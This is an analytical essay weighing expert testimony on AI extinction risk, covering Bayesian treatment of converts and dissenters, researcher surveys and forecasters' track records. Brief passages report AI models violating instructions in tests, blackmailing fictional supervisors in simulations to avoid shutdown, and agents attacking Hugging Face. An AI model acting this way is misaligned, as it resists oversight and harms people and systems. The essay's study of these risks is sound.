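LeCun was as close to Hinton as Bengio was, and he disagrees. That is good evidence that the pioneers don't just follow one another, so Bengio's agreement wasn't guaranteed. LeCun's closeness to Hinton also makes his dissent more informative. If he had the same 70% and 50% chances of turning after Hinton did, his chances of not turning were 30% and 50%, a likelihood ratio of 0.6. The ratio would have been 0.75 if he had no ties to Hinton. The listener who had reached 55% should lower that to about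 42%. A listener who thinks these men influence each other more should give less weight to Bengio's agreement and more to LeCun's dissent.

The companies' researchers have many ties as well. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI. John Schulman, the first name on the July letter, has worked at OpenAI and Anthropic and is now chief scientist of Thinking Machines. Jan Leike led OpenAI's Superalignment team with Sutskever and signed the letter as an Anthropic employee. Many safety researchers also know each other socially and have read the same books and forum posts. Even the warnings Musk and Altman gave before they had an AI company to promote share a source. Musk recommended Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* on Twitter in 2014, and Altman recommended it in his 2015 post.

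Readers of *Superintelligence* could all have picked up the same mistake from it, because no experiment has yet tested what it says about AI far more capable than people. A shared reading list isn't suspicious in itself. Physicists all learn from much the same textbooks, and that is less of a worry because experiments have tested what the textbooks teach.

### What a signature says

A signature on an open letter is evidence only of the weakest view that would lead someone to sign it. The one-sentence Statement on AI Risk of May 2023, which Altman and Amodei signed as well as Hinton and Bengio, said only that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Someone who put that risk at 1% could agree with it. Signers also had very little to lose, particularly employees whose chief executives had signed.

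The July 2026 letter says there is "a real risk" that AI development will accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the systems, according to 6abc's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*. It asks governments to prepare tools for slowing down, but doesn't ask anyone to slow down yet, as thezvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic signed although he doesn't think the current pace is dangerous. Nate Kratzer of Meta thinks good outcomes are the most likely. If a researcher had a 60% chance of signing when the risk claim is true and 50% when it is false, one signature would have a likelihood ratio of only 1.2, even from someone with no ties to the other signers.

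Signing was also fairly safe. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), so its employees were endorsing a text their own company had worked on. On the first day, the list had 533 people from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Anthropic and OpenAI supplied about three quarters of the names, although Google employs far more people than either.

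Of the 1,134 signers, 867 gave their names and 267, or 24%, stayed anonymous. The 2024 letter that asked companies to let employees criticise them had 13 signers, six of them anonymous, The Hill reported. That letter criticised the signers' own employers or former employers, so a named signature on it is much better evidence of sincerity. But it was mostly about the right to warn, so it is weaker evidence of how large the danger is.

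People who signed the July letter after it was published could see who had signed before them. Fortune (2026) counted more than 1,200 signers a day later, and by early August there were 1,324, including Sutskever, according to the programmer Simon Willison. Some people signed to influence others. Schulman wrote that the letter would help establish "common knowledge" that AI companies may need to coordinate. That is a sensible reason to sign, but it doesn't require any new evidence of danger.

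In September 2026 Hinton and Bengio published a joint paper with Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and others. Co-authors take on more responsibility than people who sign a letter, because critics can ask them to defend the paper's reasoning, and a weak argument can damage their reputations. These co-authors may also have corrected each other's mistakes. But the paper presents one set of arguments, and Pachocki and Clark had both signed the July letter. Anyone who counts the letter, the paper and each author's interviews separately will count some people three times.

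### What independent confirmation would look like

Ten people who each toss a coin to decide whether AI is dangerous are independent witnesses, but their answers are useless as evidence. Wright (2024), in *The Value of Independence between Experts*, argues that expert groups benefit from members who think for themselves and have different skills and knowledge, because such groups can challenge a hypothesis in more ways. He compares asking ten identical experts to checking the same evidence ten times.

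Better confirmation of the pioneers' warnings would therefore come from people with different training who studied different evidence, ideally before they knew what Hinton thought. A security specialist could study how often companies contain their AI agents and how often the agents get out. A historian could examine how quickly governments corrected failures in earlier technologies. Each could confirm only part of the argument, and either might find the pioneers wrong. In the earlier four-step estimate of just under 10%, the listener gave a 50% chance that companies and governments wouldn't correct a loss of control in time. If a historian convinced the listener that this chance was 20%, the estimate would fall to about 4%.

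People inside the same circle can also produce independent evidence. METR's staff know many of the researchers at the companies they evaluate, and David Sacks has complained that they are too close to Anthropic. But METR worked from OpenAI's internal records when it investigated the attack on Hugging Face. Those records would have contained the same messages between the agents even if METR's investigators had never worried about AI.

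## What do the researchers who were not persuaded show?

Yann LeCun has known Hinton since the 1980s and has heard his argument many times. He still thinks the risk of an unstoppable AI takeover is overblown, according to TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026). Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, isn't persuaded either. In June 2023 she and LeCun argued against Bengio and Max Tegmark in a public debate in Toronto about whether AI research poses an existential threat. Mitchell and LeCun were on the same side, but they reject slightly different steps in the argument.

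### LeCun's case

LeCun doubts that today's language models are on the way to human-level intelligence. They learn mainly from text, which leaves out most of what a child or a cat knows about how objects move. He also thinks they are poor at planning, which requires imagining the results of several actions and choosing one. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024 and called for urgent work on controlling AI smarter than people, LeCun replied that researchers would first need some hint of a design for a system smarter than a house cat.

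In two small surveys, many researchers shared this doubt. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, and only 27% agreed that existing methods could produce AI better at science than the best human scientists. In October 2026, the news site Cybernews asked 103 researchers about AI that matches a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks. About 52% said it would take a fundamental breakthrough, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*.

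But this doubt is mostly a reason to expect the danger later, and the risk claim doesn't depend on timing. LeCun is also trying to build what he thinks is missing, at a company that works on AI with an internal model of the physical world. If he succeeds, his systems will be good at planning, which is one of the abilities that would make a badly behaved AI dangerous. His case against the risk claim therefore depends on whether people can control such systems.

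In 2019 LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in *Scientific American* that people confuse intelligence with the wish to dominate. Evolution gave social animals like us a drive to survive and to gain status, and a machine need have neither. In a 2022 paper and many talks since, LeCun has described a system that predicts the outcome of each plan it might follow and picks the one with the lowest cost. In simplified form:

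total cost = how far the plan falls short of the task + penalties for unsafe outcomes

Engineers would hard-wire some of the penalties so the system couldn't learn to ignore them. A household robot with a large enough penalty for hurting people would never choose a plan in which it expected to hurt someone.

Hinton's argument assumes only that a machine has a goal that is easier to achieve with more control, not that it wishes to dominate. To prevent this, LeCun's penalties would have to cover every harmful way of gaining control, and the robot would have to foresee the harm. LeCun expects engineers to find and fix such gaps, as they did with jet engines, but that works only if the early failures are small enough for people to survive and learn from.

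TVW also reports that AI models have violated their instructions during testing and have hacked into real companies. In simulations, some tried to blackmail fictional supervisors to avoid being shut down. This is evidence against the idea that a machine will protect itself only if somebody builds in a survival drive. LeCun can answer that these were language models, which learn from human writing and lack the hard-wired penalties he proposes. But the leading companies are building language models. Even if his design works and shows that AI can be built safely, the risk claim also depends on whether people will build it that way.

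LeCun sees a different danger. TVW quotes him as saying that "capture and centralized control of AI is the biggest danger", because people will get nearly all their information through AI. This concern gives him a reason to defend open models and oppose safety rules that only giant companies could meet, but it has no bearing on whether a system could escape its makers' control.

### Mitchell's case

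Mitchell objects to the view of intelligence behind the argument. Stuart Russell has imagined a superintelligent system that is told to return carbon dioxide to preindustrial levels and does so by getting rid of people. In a 2019 article for *The New York Times*, Mitchell replied that a machine able to outwit humanity would need a rich understanding of the world. She doubted that it could have that understanding and still lack the common sense to see what people wanted. In her view, human intelligence is closely tied to goals and values, and engineers can't simply increase intelligence while leaving out the rest.

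In a 2021 paper, *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think*, she warned against treating every success on a narrow task as a step towards general intelligence. She repeated an old joke that this is like saying the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. She also thinks researchers mislead themselves when they describe what their programs do with words such as "understand".

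Her reply to Russell leaves a gap, because an AI could understand what people want and still act against it, as a con artist does when he robs his victim. Many people who worry about alignment expect AI to know what we meant, but fear that training will have given it a slightly different goal, which it will follow instead. The simulated blackmail looks more like this than like a misunderstanding, since a model can't blackmail a supervisor without some grasp of what the supervisor cares about.

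Mitchell's warning about narrow tasks is also somewhat less convincing than it was in 2021. A single model now writes software and explains jokes, so it is harder to say which of its abilities are still narrow. This doesn't mean that more of the same training will produce superintelligence.

LeCun relies on engineers to give AI safe goals, while Mitchell doubts that a very intelligent machine would pursue a senseless goal. Either argument could be wrong without undermining the other, so together they are better evidence than one argument made by two people. But both researchers have a low opinion of current language models, and if they are wrong about those, both will have underestimated how soon controlling AI becomes urgent.

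### Fifty researchers and one convert

A scientist who hears the arguments and stays calm gives a newspaper very little to report. To see how much this matters, suppose there are 50 well-known AI researchers, and each has a 10% chance of publicly turning if the risk claim is true and a 5% chance if it is false. If a listener had picked one of them in advance and that person turned, the likelihood ratio would be 2. But most listeners hear about whichever researcher happens to turn. The chance that at least one of the 50 does so is

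1 − 0.9⁵⁰ = 99.5% if the claim is true

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ = 92.3% if the claim is false

A convert was almost certain to appear whether or not the risk claim is true, so the ratio of the two probabilities is only about 1.08. A listener who gave the claim a 30% chance should move to about 32%.

A full count would be much more informative. With these chances, we would expect five converts if the claim is true and two or three if it is false. If exactly five of the 50 turned, the ratio is about 2.8 and the 30% rises to 55%. If exactly two turned, the ratio is about 0.3 and the 30% falls to 11%. The same two famous converts can therefore be evidence against the risk claim if 48 comparable people had the same chance to join them and didn't.

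Nobody has compiled such a list, but we can look at a smaller group, the winners of the 2018 Turing Award. The judges chose Hinton, Bengio and LeCun before the warnings began, so their choice didn't depend on who would later turn. Suppose each man had a 50% chance of turning if the risk claim is true and a 25% chance if it is false. The two who turned contribute a ratio of 2 each, and LeCun, who did not, contributes 50 ÷ 75, or 0.67. The product is about 2.7, which raises the listener's probability from 30% to 53%. This calculation treats the three as independent, while the earlier one allowed for the ties between them and ended at about 42%.

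We should still be a little suspicious of this choice of group, because people who cite it already know which of its members turned toward safety. If we add Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for their work on how machines learn from rewards, and count both as not having turned, the ratio falls from 2.7 to about 1.2. Barto has criticised companies for releasing AI without enough testing, which falls well short of warning about extinction. Sutton expects AI to succeed humanity and thinks we should welcome it, so he accepts part of the pioneers' forecast but doesn't consider it a catastrophe.

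### People who became less worried

It is hard to name a celebrated scientist who made the opposite change to Hinton's, going from public alarm about AI to announcing that the danger was small. Alex Turner may come closest, although he is much less famous. His doctoral research included theorems showing that, in certain simplified settings, the best strategy for most goals is to keep many options open. Other people cited them as evidence that AI would seek power. In 2024 he published an essay arguing that many arguments for existential risk from AI are wrong, including some that relied on his theorems. But he didn't claim that AI was safe, and two years later he was warning the public about it himself.

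Turner's change is well documented because he explained it at length, but mostly specialists read his explanation. Other cases are partial. Bengio told *Fortune* in January 2026 that he had become much more optimistic because he thought LawZero's research pointed to a technical solution. After the attack on Hugging Face that summer, he began to expect trouble sooner. Altman sounds calmer now than he did in 2015, but he also has a company to defend.

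Few researchers have gone from alarmed to calm, but this is weaker evidence of danger than it looks. If 45 of our 50 researchers were calm in 2022 and five were alarmed, and everyone had the same 10% chance of changing sides, we would expect four or five to become alarmed and probably nobody to become calm. People who stop worrying also have less reason to announce it, and some may just stop talking about the risk.

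In late 2026 opinion was still moving towards concern. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that some formerly more sceptical industry watchers had partly changed their minds. The most influential new evidence was a METR report of 5 November. Four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that AI development there was going very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI itself. Anthropic removed the most important data from the published version because it considered them proprietary. One sceptic of an intelligence explosion complained that the report "is missing too much". That objection is reasonable when the most important data are withheld, and a person could raise it without being especially resistant to bad news.

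### Asking the whole field

Survey organisers decide whom to ask before they know the answers, so a survey can select thousands of researchers without regard to their views, as the Turing Award selected three. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has run the best-known survey in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. It collected the latest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026.

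Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the organisers of the latest round wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals in 2023. They received 2,052 responses (10%) and kept 1,580 after removing people they had invited by mistake. In the main question, they asked respondents how likely they thought it was that future progress in AI would lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The mean answer was 18.3% and the median was 10%. Across this question and two variants, 51% of researchers gave at least 10%.

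The risk claim's threshold therefore falls almost exactly in the middle of the field's answers. Hinton can't say that his colleagues broadly agree with him, but too many of them are worried for LeCun to call them a fringe. The answers also vary widely. Hanania points out in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of researchers gave 1% or less and a quarter gave 25% or more.

The median had doubled from 5% the year before, but this probably doesn't reflect a large shift in opinion. People like to answer in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when a few people in the middle change their answers. The mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. The survey also asks a new set of researchers each time, so it can't show how many individuals changed their minds. In the 2023 round, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) found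 that between 38% and 51% of researchers gave at least 10%, depending on how the question was worded.

Researchers' forecasts of when AI will arrive have changed more. Asked for the year by which there is a 50% chance that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they answered 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. But when asked in 2024 about automating every occupation, they answered 2098. A 56-year gap between answers to such similar questions suggests that many researchers haven't thought the matter through, so we shouldn't rely on their exact numbers for risk either.

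### Who answered?

A 10% response rate would be a serious problem if worried researchers were more likely to respond. If researchers who put the risk at 10% or more were twice as likely to respond as everyone else, the 51% in the sample would correspond to about 34% of the field. If they were half as likely to respond, the true figure would be about 68%. Even at the lower figure, about one researcher in three would put the risk at 10% or more.

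AI Impacts' *FAQ*, written mainly about the 2023 round, gives several reasons for thinking the bias is smaller than that. The invitation said only that the survey was about the future of AI progress, so most respondents couldn't have known that extinction would come up. About 95% of those who began the 2023 survey finished it, so few can have quit because of the question. The strongest evidence is that respondents who said they had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same 5% median as everyone else. It is unlikely that they took the survey because they were already campaigning about AI risk.

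Mitchell had criticised an earlier round in 2023, when campaigners were saying that half of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction from AI. She pointed out that only 162 people had answered the question behind that claim. AI Impacts responds to this kind of objection by explaining that it assigns different versions of the question at random, so a smaller number of answers doesn't mean that everyone else refused. That is a good defence of the sampling, but some people still quote the figure carelessly. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute told TVW that the median view was something like a 10% chance that AI "kills us all", but the question also covers permanent disempowerment. AI Impacts says there is some evidence that respondents put only a small part of their estimate on literal extinction.

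Its *FAQ* also mentions an experiment in which people gave extinction probabilities nearly a million times lower when they were shown examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X". AI Impacts knows of only one such result and doubts that it would hold up widely. If it did, an answer of 5% would mean much less than it appears to.

Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented in the 2024 survey, because those companies now publish less, and they may well be more worried than the researchers who were surveyed. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, and found the academics more sceptical than the company researchers about explosive growth in AI. Company researchers see more of the newest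 systems, but people who expect explosive growth have more reason to join a company trying to bring it about.

Surveys that record only numerical estimates leave out people who think the risk can't be estimated. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that when the newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* polled 50 Nordic researchers and experts, some said far too little was known to estimate the risk, and others considered the evidence for a catastrophe very weak. The highest estimates, 60% to 80% by 2050, came from three mathematics professors at one university in Gothenburg.

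### Do calm researchers know the arguments?

The 111 respondents to Severin Field's survey, most of them academics, tended to fall into two camps. One camp sees AI as a controllable tool. Its members tend to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn off an AI that misbehaves, and that others overstate the catastrophic risks. The other camp expects advanced AI to behave like an agent and to develop drives for self-preservation and control. Someone who rejects one worry about AI will therefore often reject several.

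The camps disagree less about what researchers should do. About 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so some respondents must have agreed with both statements. Those answers are consistent if the respondents think the risk is real but Hinton exaggerates it.

Field also asked how well people knew certain terms, and 63% of respondents had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had only heard of it. This is the technical name for the idea behind Hinton's main worry, that systems with almost any goal will seek more control. The least concerned respondents also tended to be the least familiar with such terms.

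The calm researchers may have read little because they already found the idea implausible, just as most astronomers don't study astrology, so the correlation doesn't show that reading more would worry them. About 9% of respondents were safety researchers, most of them from a single AI safety fellowship. These ten or so people knew the terms and were worried, so they alone could produce part of the correlation. The most concerned respondents were also slightly less familiar with machine learning, so a critic could argue that they would worry less if they knew more about it.

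AI Impacts' result also suggests that ignorance is a poor general explanation for why researchers weren't persuaded. The median estimate from people who had thought little about smarter-than-human machines was the same as the whole sample's, and those who had thought a lot gave similar or somewhat higher estimates. Ignorance can't explain LeCun's view, since he has publicly argued with Russell about instrumental convergence. But when a researcher is calm and has never come across the argument for AI risk, their calm is little evidence about whether the argument is sound, because they haven't evaluated it.

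### Groups that chose themselves

Estimates rise steeply when the people answering have come together because they are interested in the danger.

| Who answered | When | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors at six AI venues | 2023 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Authors at six AI venues | December 2024 | 10% | 18.3% |
| AI safety leaders at a summit | February 2026 | 25% | 34.1% |
| Audience at a Harvard event on AI risk | About two years after the 2023 survey | 40–60% | 50.5% |

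The third row comes from 59 people at an invitation-only summit on existential risk who let the organisers publish their estimates of the chance of extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. The estimates ranged from 5% to 95%. One critic complained that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a set of views, recommended essays promoting some of those views, and then polled them. The organisers accepted part of this but thought the essays had less influence than he suggested. Either way, people who decide that AI is safe rarely become leaders in AI safety, so the 25% reflects the level of concern among people already worried about AI.

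These leaders agreed with LeCun on one point, which was where their field should put more effort. Of the 59, 43 wanted more effort put into the danger that people use AI to seize power. On average, the group slightly favoured putting less into the danger that AI takes over by itself.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares the Harvard audience with the researchers surveyed in 2023. The audience's numbers were higher, probably in large part because of who chose to attend, but also because the question was worded differently and AI had advanced for two more years. We would expect much lower numbers from an audience that had come to hear LeCun.

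### Does disagreement mean danger?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, treat the disagreement among AI researchers as evidence in itself and think it should worry us. In *But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, they argue that experts in a mature field don't disagree this much about how a machine will behave. They say that practically every scientist on the Manhattan Project would have agreed that a global thermonuclear war could be catastrophic, whereas two of the three Turing laureates sound the alarm about superintelligence and the third dismisses it. They conclude that the study of AI is still at a stage like alchemy.

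The comparison is slightly too favorable to physics. The Manhattan Project's scientists agreed that their bomb would be destructive because they had designed it to be. Still, Yudkowsky and Soares are probably right that AI is an immature science, since the people who train the networks can't explain most of what happens inside them.

But researchers in an immature field can raise false alarms as easily as they can miss real dangers. An alchemist who doesn't understand his furnace can't reliably predict whether it will explode, so we shouldn't put much trust in either his warnings or his reassurances.

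We can work out how expert disagreement should change a listener's estimate of the risk. Suppose an ideal assessor would put the risk at 0.1%, 10% or 80%. Suppose also that experts have an 80% chance of being divided if that estimate is 10%, but only a 10% chance if it is 0.1% or 80%, because the evidence would then be clear. An optimist and a pessimist then learn that the experts disagree.

| | Chance the answer is 0.1% | Chance it is 10% | Chance it is 80% | Overall risk |
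|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist before | 80% | 19% | 1% | 2.8% |
| Optimist after | 34% | 65% | 0.4% | 6.9% |
| Pessimist before | 10% | 40% | 50% | 44% |
| Pessimist after | 3% | 84% | 13% | 19% |

The disagreement should make the optimist more worried and the pessimist less so. Yudkowsky and Soares could object that a field as confused as this one might fail to recognise even an enormous danger. If experts would also be divided 80% of the time when the danger is enormous, the pessimist's estimate no longer falls, and ends at about 48%. But a field that confused might equally fail to recognise that a danger is tiny. If experts are just as likely to be divided whichever answer is correct, their disagreement is not evidence, and neither the optimist nor the pessimist should change their estimate.

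One of Hanania's readers suggested another reason the experts differ. Some of the optimists may expect governments to restrict or ban dangerous AI in time. If so, their low estimates of the risk would not be an argument against regulation, because those optimists already expect it to happen.

Yudkowsky and Soares make a stronger argument when they explain why the field's immaturity isn't reassuring. Physicists who still disagreed about the basic properties of matter couldn't have built an atomic bomb, so a bystander could infer from their disagreement that cities were safe for the time being. AI companies don't need that kind of understanding, because they train their systems instead of designing them piece by piece, and the systems keep getting more capable while the experts disagree.

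## How good have these people's forecasts been?

Researchers who disagree about extinction have also made forecasts about nearer events, and enough time has passed to check many of them. Goldman thought an expert's track record might be a layperson's best evidence about that expert. A forecast can count towards that record if it has a date and a clear outcome, such as the score an AI system will reach on a test, how soon hospitals will use it, or how it will behave.

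### Calibration

A forecaster is well calibrated if the events they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time, and the same holds for their other percentages. If a weather forecaster gives a 10% chance of rain on 100 days, it should rain on about 10 of them. If it rains on 30, the forecaster was too confident of dry weather. A useful forecaster also gives higher probabilities on the days when it does rain. In a place where it rains one day in ten, someone could say "10%" every morning without looking outside and be well calibrated, but their forecasts wouldn't help anyone tell wet days from dry ones.

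It takes many forecasts to judge how well calibrated someone is. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance to each of 20 unrelated disasters, and none of them happens. If each disaster really had a 10% chance, there would be a 12% chance of seeing none. If each had a 1% chance, there would be an 82% chance. The result is therefore decent evidence that the forecaster exaggerated, with a likelihood ratio of about 7, but it isn't proof. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun haven't published nearly that many dated forecasts with probabilities, so nobody can calculate how well calibrated they are. We can only compare a few of their remarks with what happened.

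### Hinton and the radiologists

Hinton's best forecast was that neural networks would work, though he gave no date. The economist Joshua Gans describes this as a thirty-year bet that proved nearly everyone else wrong. Hinton was much worse at judging how fast neural networks would improve. In 2023 he told *The New York Times* that he used to think AI smarter than people was "30 to 50 years or even longer away". If he is right that it is closer than that, his earlier estimate was far too long.

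In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton overestimated how soon AI would outperform radiologists. At a conference in Toronto, he compared them to the cartoon coyote that has already run off the cliff. He said people should stop training radiologists because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than them in five years, though he added that "it might be ten years" (Data Skeptic has the full quotation). According to a trainee radiologist writing in The New Republic, he also said there were already plenty of radiologists. The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the room, recalls that Yoshua Bengio and Richard Sutton were on stage with Hinton and neither objected.

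The five years ran out in 2021. A user in the forum thread *Does anyone know of any AI-related predictions by Hinton?* calculated that the ten-year version would run out in November 2026. By May 2025 the Mayo Clinic had 400 radiologists, 55% more than in 2016, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*. The average American radiologist earned $571,000 in 2025 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), which gives no sign that hospitals had stopped needing them. The trainee knew at least a few people who had chosen other careers because of predictions like Hinton's.

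Hinton conceded in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly. He said he had meant only the analysis of images, and that he was wrong about the timing but not the direction. He now expects a "combination of A.I. and a radiologist" to do most of the interpreting, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*. The claim about image analysis is much more reasonable, since AI is often very good at finding and measuring one kind of abnormality, such as a lung lesion. But it would justify ending the training of radiologists only if analysing images were nearly the whole job, and the labour economist David Autor told the *Times* that radiologists "do a lot more than reading scans" (excerpted in New Savanna, 2025).

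Hinton knew what neural networks could learn from images, but not what radiologists' work involved or how hospitals change. The Decoder points out that cultural, organisational and legal obstacles would slow automation even where it was technically possible. His mistake is a good reason to discount his predictions about how quickly people will hand work over to AI. It matters less for dangers that don't depend on the affected party agreeing to use the AI, as with OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face.

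It is also a reason to be wary of his certainty. In September 2026 he told Congress it had "maybe a year" to act, but he didn't say what would have happened by then, so nobody will be able to check whether he was right.

### LeCun's limits

LeCun has tended to underestimate language models. On Lex Fridman's podcast in January 2022, he said that a model trained only on text, even "GPT-5000", would never learn that an object on a table moves when you push the table, because he believed no text in the world explained this. Chatbots were answering such questions correctly within about a year. He had claimed that they couldn't get the answer from text at all, so his forecast was wrong even if they answer without understanding.

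In 2023 he made a more mathematical argument. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If each token has a chance *e* of taking the answer off course for good, the chance that an answer of *n* tokens stays correct is

(1 − e)ⁿ

If each token has a 1% chance of being wrong, a 100-token answer has a 37% chance of being correct, and a 1,000-token answer has a chance of about 0.004%. LeCun concluded that this kind of model was doomed and predicted that nobody in their right mind would be using it in five years.

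The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that a model can't recover from a mistake. Models trained to reason at length often go back and correct themselves. In July 2025 AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school mathematicians. A proof there and the reasoning behind it can run to many thousands of tokens. LeCun's five-year forecast runs until 2028, but in 2026 the leading companies were still building on such models.

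His broader claim, that language models won't reach human-level intelligence, has no date and may yet prove true. These two misses should make a listener slower to believe him when he calls a limit fundamental. They are very weak evidence about whether his hard-wired penalties would keep a machine safe.

### Kokotajlo's two scenarios

Daniel Kokotajlo has made far more forecasts that can be checked. In August 2021, before he joined OpenAI and more than a year before ChatGPT, he published "What 2026 Looks Like", a year-by-year story about AI. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says he "got it all right", but lists exceptions. The United States restricted chip exports to China in late 2022, when he had expected it in mid-2024. AI first beat people at the negotiation game Diplomacy in late 2022, three years earlier than he had predicted. The rise in AI-written propaganda that he predicted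 didn't happen.

That is an impressive result for a five-year forecast, but Scott Alexander graded it while introducing a new scenario he had written with Kokotajlo and others. How much credit Kokotajlo deserves also depends on what other well-informed people expected in 2021. If most specialists in large language models would have made a similar forecast, his success is evidence for their shared outlook more than for his own judgement.

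The new scenario, *AI 2027*, came out in April 2025. In it, AI takes over programming and then AI research, and becomes superintelligent during 2027. In one of its two endings, AI kills everyone. In February, Kokotajlo's team checked the scenario's predictions for 2025 and found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace (AI Futures Project, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, 2026). At that pace, the events predicted for the 21 months between publication and the start of 2027 would take about 32 months, so the dangerous part of the story would begin around the end of 2027 and finish in mid-2029. That delay matters a great deal for government planning, but it hardly affects the risk claim.

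The 65% combines very different results. The team expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue grew slightly faster than predicted, to about $20 billion a year rather than $18 billion. The team got 65% by averaging over categories. Averaging over individual predictions gave 75%, which the team considers a worse measure because nearly half of the predictions were about computing power.

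In August 2026 the AI Futures Project raised its estimate to between 70% and 90%, or about 75%. Some of that rise may come from a change of method, since the team dropped its benchmark predictions for mid-2025, which included one of its clearest misses. The team openly acknowledged other misses. Its largest error was in predicting how prominent AI would be in the public's mind, at least by the survey it had chosen as the measure. It also expected China to merge its AI projects by mid-2026, which hasn't happened as far as the team knows.

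People can grade their own forecasts too generously without meaning to, but *Checking in on AI-2027*, written by an outsider, rated the team's forecasts more favorably than the team did. It estimated that reality was only about a month behind the scenario at the end of September 2025. A critic writing on *Second Thoughts* pointed to the low score for how much AI was speeding up research. One of the forecasters replied that the score was low mostly because the team had lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping when the scenario began. Anyone who quotes the 65% should keep in mind that it depends on many such choices.

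The team pushed its dates back during 2025, then brought them forward again in April 2026. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. METR's report of 5 November put the recent speed-up in Anthropic's models at about 1.9 times, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was now speeding up AI research by as much as *AI 2027* had forecast for five months later. They all expected AI that could replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed development.

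In August, even the most aggressive version of their own model had given less than a 4% chance to such a large speed-up by November. The surprise suggests that the model was missing something, as the team says, but one miss at those odds doesn't make someone a bad forecaster. Their new dates also rely heavily on METR's report, and Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the company's redactions make it harder to check, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks such a system probably won't arrive in 2027, but he puts the chance only a little below one half.

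### Insiders who were early and insiders who were right

The speed-up surprised METR's own staff and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, asks why they were surprised. People at Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months that progress was accelerating. Six weeks earlier, Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5 times. Outsiders had discounted those statements, partly because the companies profit from sounding powerful. This time the insiders were closer to METR's figure than the independent experts were.

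They have often been too early as well. Elon Musk predicted that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025, which *2025 in AI predictions* marks as mostly false. An AI researcher gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics that year, and none did. Anthropic has forecast "powerful AI" by early 2027, so the result will be known within months. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* had to work out exactly what the company was predicting before the forecast could be tested, and judged it unlikely to come true.

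### Specialists against superforecasters

Most of these examples come from people who were already well known, often for having been right about something. The Forecasting Research Institute avoided this problem by choosing its forecasters first and then waiting to see how accurate they were. From June to October 2022 it ran a tournament in which 169 people answered 172 questions about threats to humanity. Some were specialists in the subjects, and others were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts in scored tournaments. The median AI specialist put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster at 0.38%.

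The organisers rewarded participants for persuading each other, but the two groups' views hardly changed. The institute then brought together 22 people with more extreme views. The worried half put the risk at about 25% and the sceptics at 0.1%. Each person spent between 50 and 100 hours on the subject and learned to explain the other side's arguments, but their views still barely changed. They also looked for events before 2030 that might settle the matter, and expected the best one to close the gap by only about one percentage point.

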